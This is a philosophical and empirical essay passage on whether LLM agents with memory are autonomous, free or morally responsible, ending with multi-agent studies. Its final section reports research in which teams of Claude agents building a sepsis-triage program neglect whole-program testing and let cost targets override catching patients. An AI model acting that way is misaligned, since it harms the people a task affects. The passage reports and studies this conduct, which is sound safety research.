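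The context changes at every step of a task, even faster than the notes. If it contains two examples of how a shop numbers its orders, the network can number a third order in the same way. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats this *in-context learning* as a way to acquire a capability while the weights stay fixed.

Stored text can improve an agent's work. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), agents with a frozen model succeeded more often with relevant records than with random ones, so having more text does not alone explain the benefit. The records also changed what the agents did, and therefore what they could learn from later.

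But text can also mislead the agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a repair rule from boundary cases, such as the first or last item in a list. If all tasks share one memory, the rule may later turn up in a prompt about sorting, where it doesn't belong. *Continual Learning in Transition* adds that old and poor entries accumulate until they dominate what the agent retrieves, so an external memory needs a way to forget.

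These agents are good evidence against the claim that high-level adaptation needs adaptable lower layers. The worker improves from task to task while the rules of the network, the loop's code and the processor stay the same. The memory could be counted as a lower layer that changes, but only its stored content changes, and needing changeable content is a much weaker requirement than needing changeable rules. Bennett's theorem doesn't support the claim either, since it requires the lower layer to leave options open, not to change.

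Frozen weights limit how much an agent can learn at once. If a token takes 17 bits, a 200,000-token context holds 3.4 million bits, or 425 kilobytes. At one byte per weight, the network holds about a terabyte, roughly 2.4 million times as much. A larger store of notes helps only partly, because the agent has to choose which notes to fit into the context for each decision.

In some products the weights change too. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a cycle that produces a new version of the model every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor also retrained Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type, on data from live use every 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed as much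 as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Such updates change the network's rule in response to interactions, but any one programmer's reactions are a tiny share of the data. If we define the system as that programmer's agent, the new weights come from outside it, like a software update. The system learns from its own interactions if we define it as the whole service, including the software that trains the model.

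Changes at the two levels can also support each other. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared updates to the context with updates to the weights, and its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use their stored experience. Updating the weights can therefore help an agent adapt through its context, though such adaptation doesn't require it.

### Whether this autonomy is genuine

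Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. They use a biological sense of autonomy, which requires that an agent maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, that its norms come from that need, and that it be the source of its own interactions. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food, and it swims by itself. A hospital patient in a nurse's care also gets what they need, but the nurse performs the action.

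A language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and running it doesn't affect it. It fails the second because its developers chose the error that training reduces, and performing badly doesn't endanger the model. Barandiaran and Almendros think it partly meets the third, since a model that reads its own output, makes plans, and uses tools can do somewhat more than react to a prompt. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks.

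Memory weakens the first of these arguments. Running the network leaves no trace in it, but a loop that keeps notes changes as it runs. Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that a self can exist above the level of metabolism. A person's habits, for example, form a network that lasts because the person keeps exercising them. An agent whose notes shape its actions, and whose actions produce further notes, has something similar.

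Their best reply is that notes don't depend on the agent's activity, unlike habits, which fade without use. An unused file can stay the same for years. If somebody deletes the invoice agent's notes, the agent carries on without trying to recover them. This reply seems right for most current agents, though it is weaker for memory systems that discard entries over time. *Continual Learning in Transition* mentions one with a forgetting curve modelled on human memory.

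The argument about norms is harder to answer. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model can often identify its own errors when asked, but doesn't notice them unprompted. The invoice agent does correct its work without being asked when a test fails, but the programmers who wrote the test decided what counts as failure.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of personal autonomy. They describe a spectrum from the basic machine autonomy of a self-driving car, which needs no human input in real time, to the autonomy of mature people, who set and rank their own goals, choose among worthwhile options and revise their values after reflection. Personal autonomy depends on the options available as well as the ability to choose. In an example from the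 philosopher Joseph Raz, a man trapped in a pit can decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later, but he hardly directs his own life.

Formosa and colleagues place current AI near the machine end because its developers set its objectives and it can't critically revise the values training gave it. They compare it to a person formed by an oppressive upbringing.

Part of Formosa and colleagues' case is now out of date for agents. They follow Floridi in saying that models such as ChatGPT can't learn from experience in real time, but agents with memory can. Their point about values is stronger, because an agent that has learned a new test command hasn't reconsidered what it is working for. Their comparison with oppression supports less than they conclude. Someone with an oppressive upbringing may be less autonomous than others but is still an agent, whereas Formosa and colleagues doubt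 that current AI has even basic agency. They could reply that such a person can still reflect on the values of that upbringing, while a model that writes "I respect myself" has no self-respect to reflect on.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a standard that requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does must be "up to it", as it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off a table but not whether to shed hair. This means that the agent's actions and goals must always reflect its environment, the range of things it can do and its *accessible history*, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that designs with memory and tools suggested a way forward. The invoice agent now has an accessible history. It affects the agent's intermediate goals,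 such as which file to check first, but the main goal still comes from the programmer.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that agents which combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act have *functional free will*. This requires acting on goals, having genuine alternatives and controlling one's actions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that the functional version sets aside whether anyone is free in an ultimate sense. Martela's two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that we have to assume free will in such agents to understand how they work and predict what they will do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes much the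 same test: whether there are good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent with choice and control.

The invoice agent does well on this test. Someone who knows its goal can predict that it will look for the code that calculates tax and leave the files unchanged if the programmer asks only for the cause. Nobody could make these predictions by reading a trillion weights. The agent also has alternatives in List's sense. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same context can lead to different repairs. If an engineer turns off the randomness, each context has only one continuation (apart from small rounding effects), and the alternatives disappear at the level of the loop. But they can remain at the level of the worker, where the recorded messages don't determine which file the agent opens first.

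A critic could object that we don't need goals to explain the agent's behaviour, because running a second copy with the same context, tool results and random numbers would predict every step without mentioning them. A defender of Martela's view can answer that the copy only reproduces the behaviour without explaining it, while knowing the goal also lets us predict what the agent would do if the request were different. The defender can add that simulating an agent shouldn't take away its free will, since people wouldn't lose theirs if a neuroscientist simulated them.

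This is a good answer to the critic, but it doesn't answer Barandiaran and Almendros. They could accept every prediction based on the agent's goals and still deny that the agent has anything to lose. Formosa and colleagues could also accept those predictions and still ask whose values the agent serves. Explanatory usefulness is evidence that the worker-level description is good, but the other two accounts require something it leaves out.

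### What is said to follow for moral standing

Martela concludes that moral responsibility may move from AI developers to the agents themselves, since free will is a key condition for responsibility, though not a sufficient one. In the Aalto University statement, Martela adds that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI, so they need to know enough moral philosophy to teach it to choose well.

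Martela's three tests leave out an important condition, the ability to recognise moral requirements. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts on purpose, but nobody blames it, because it lacks this ability. An agent could pass all three tests and still not be blameworthy for the same reason.

The bear also shows that something can be owed protection without being responsible for what it does. It is a *moral patient*, meaning that people can have duties towards it, such as not to torture it, but it is not a *moral agent*. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a future AI might be the reverse. By combining built-in ethical principles with learning, it might weigh moral considerations well enough in new situations to count as a limited moral agent. But if moral patients must be able to register consciously that something helps or frustrates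 their interests, an AI without consciousness would not be a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders had called a moral agent that is not a moral patient "utterly unrealistic".

Formosa and colleagues admit that the link between consciousness and moral patiency needs more defence, since some people think we have duties to ecosystems, which aren't conscious. If the link holds, the answers in the four-level table don't settle whether anyone can wrong the invoice agent, because a system can be interactive, autonomous and adaptable without being conscious. The dispute about autonomy matters more to those who, following Kant, base moral standing on the capacity for rational self-government.

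### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, the group can be described at a level above the single agent. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, hold that a group of agents is a society only if its members are autonomous. When trading programs carry out fixed strategies, the members of the society are therefore the firms that run the programs, not the programs themselves. Calling a group a society thus requires autonomy in its members, but only because of how the term is defined. Lee and colleagues also exclude a coding team whose planner, executor and reviewer all serve one goal, because the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole team.

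Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a group has any structure beyond its individual members. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They couldn't see one another's numbers, didn't know the size of the group and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten always named the same number, the sum would be a multiple of ten, so to reach a target such as 87 the agents had to behave differently from one another without communicating.

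One of the tests compares the group's error, meaning its distance from the target, with the separate guesses:

score = information in the group's current error about its next error − the sum of the information in each agent's current guess about that error

A positive score indicates synergy, as with the flipping device, whose next state can be predicted only by combining its current state and pulses. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group signal is whether their choices match. If a match is always followed by a match and a mismatch by a mismatch, the signal gives 1 bit about the next round while each player's choice gives none, so the score is 1. Suppose instead that the second player always copies the first, and the signal is their shared choice, which stays the same from round to round. The signal and each player's choice then give 1 bit each, so the score is 1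 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions and found synergy in all three. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, the instructions also told agents to think about what the others might do. The evidence comes from combining the groups, which gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Only about 3.5% of groups gave a significant result individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. In a second version of the test, corrected for bias, the typical score was also positive in every condition.

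The extra instruction changed how the groups worked. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, so Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with the shared feedback, not to a more complex joint structure. The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor *redundancy*, the information that agents share, predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

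Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to make this a general standard, under which behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. With two agents, there are four quantities to find (what each contributes alone, what they share and what they provide only jointly) but only three equations, so researchers must choose a definition for one of the four. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose.

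Synergy also differs from autonomy. At a level of description that includes both the guesses and the feedback, the group changes its guesses only after feedback arrives. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also occurs in very simple systems.

### Teams that act less safely than one agent

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

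In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The budget allows only 14 treatments, enough for half of the cases even if the program never makes a mistake. The agents therefore had to choose between cost and safety, which was scored as the share of sepsis cases caught.

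With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's capability, or its gap on one task, did not reliably predict how a team would behave on another.

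Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to *diffusion of responsibility*. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score (points) | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing | Share explained |
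|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly affected testing or fixing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. In the sepsis task, only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. In the news task, a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6 even when teams had both.

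The 84% figure makes the explanation look more certain than it is. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the behaviours in the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each label, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgement. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole didn't reliably help either. A team like this may still be a collective agent in the sense of Jørgensen and colleagues, with a single goal that predicts what it does, but that goal would give safety less weight than the same model does when working alone.
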